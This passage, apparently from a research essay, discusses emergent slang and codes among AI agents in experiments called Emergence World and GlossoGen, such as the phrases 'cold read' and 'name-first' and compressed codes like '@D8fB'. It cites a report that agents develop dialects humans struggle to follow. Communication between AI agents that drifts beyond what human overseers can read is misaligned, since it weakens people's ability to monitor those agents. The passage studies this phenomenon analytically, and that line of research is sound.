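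The same caution applies to the world with mixed models. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that agents used less slang when different models took part. This may be because new phrases spread most easily among agents with the same weights, if such agents are likely to use and interpret metaphors in similar ways. But a local expression, "cold read", still arose and spread in the mixed world.

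The results of Emergence World and GlossoGen also seem to conflict. In GlossoGen, codes arose only when agents had to communicate efficiently, whereas the phrases in Emergence World spread without any reward for brevity. These results may concern different phenomena. "Name-first" is a label for a practice that the group often discusses, and agents can pick it up by imitation while still writing English. A code like "@D8fB" replaces the English sentence, which takes more coordination and has little benefit unless agents need to keep messages short.

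The number of times agents used a phrase also does not show that they agreed on what it meant. One agent might use "cold read" for a check by someone who knows nothing about the dispute, and another might use it for any second opinion, but both uses would add to the count. Researchers could detect the difference by testing the phrase as they would test a term for a certified vocabulary.
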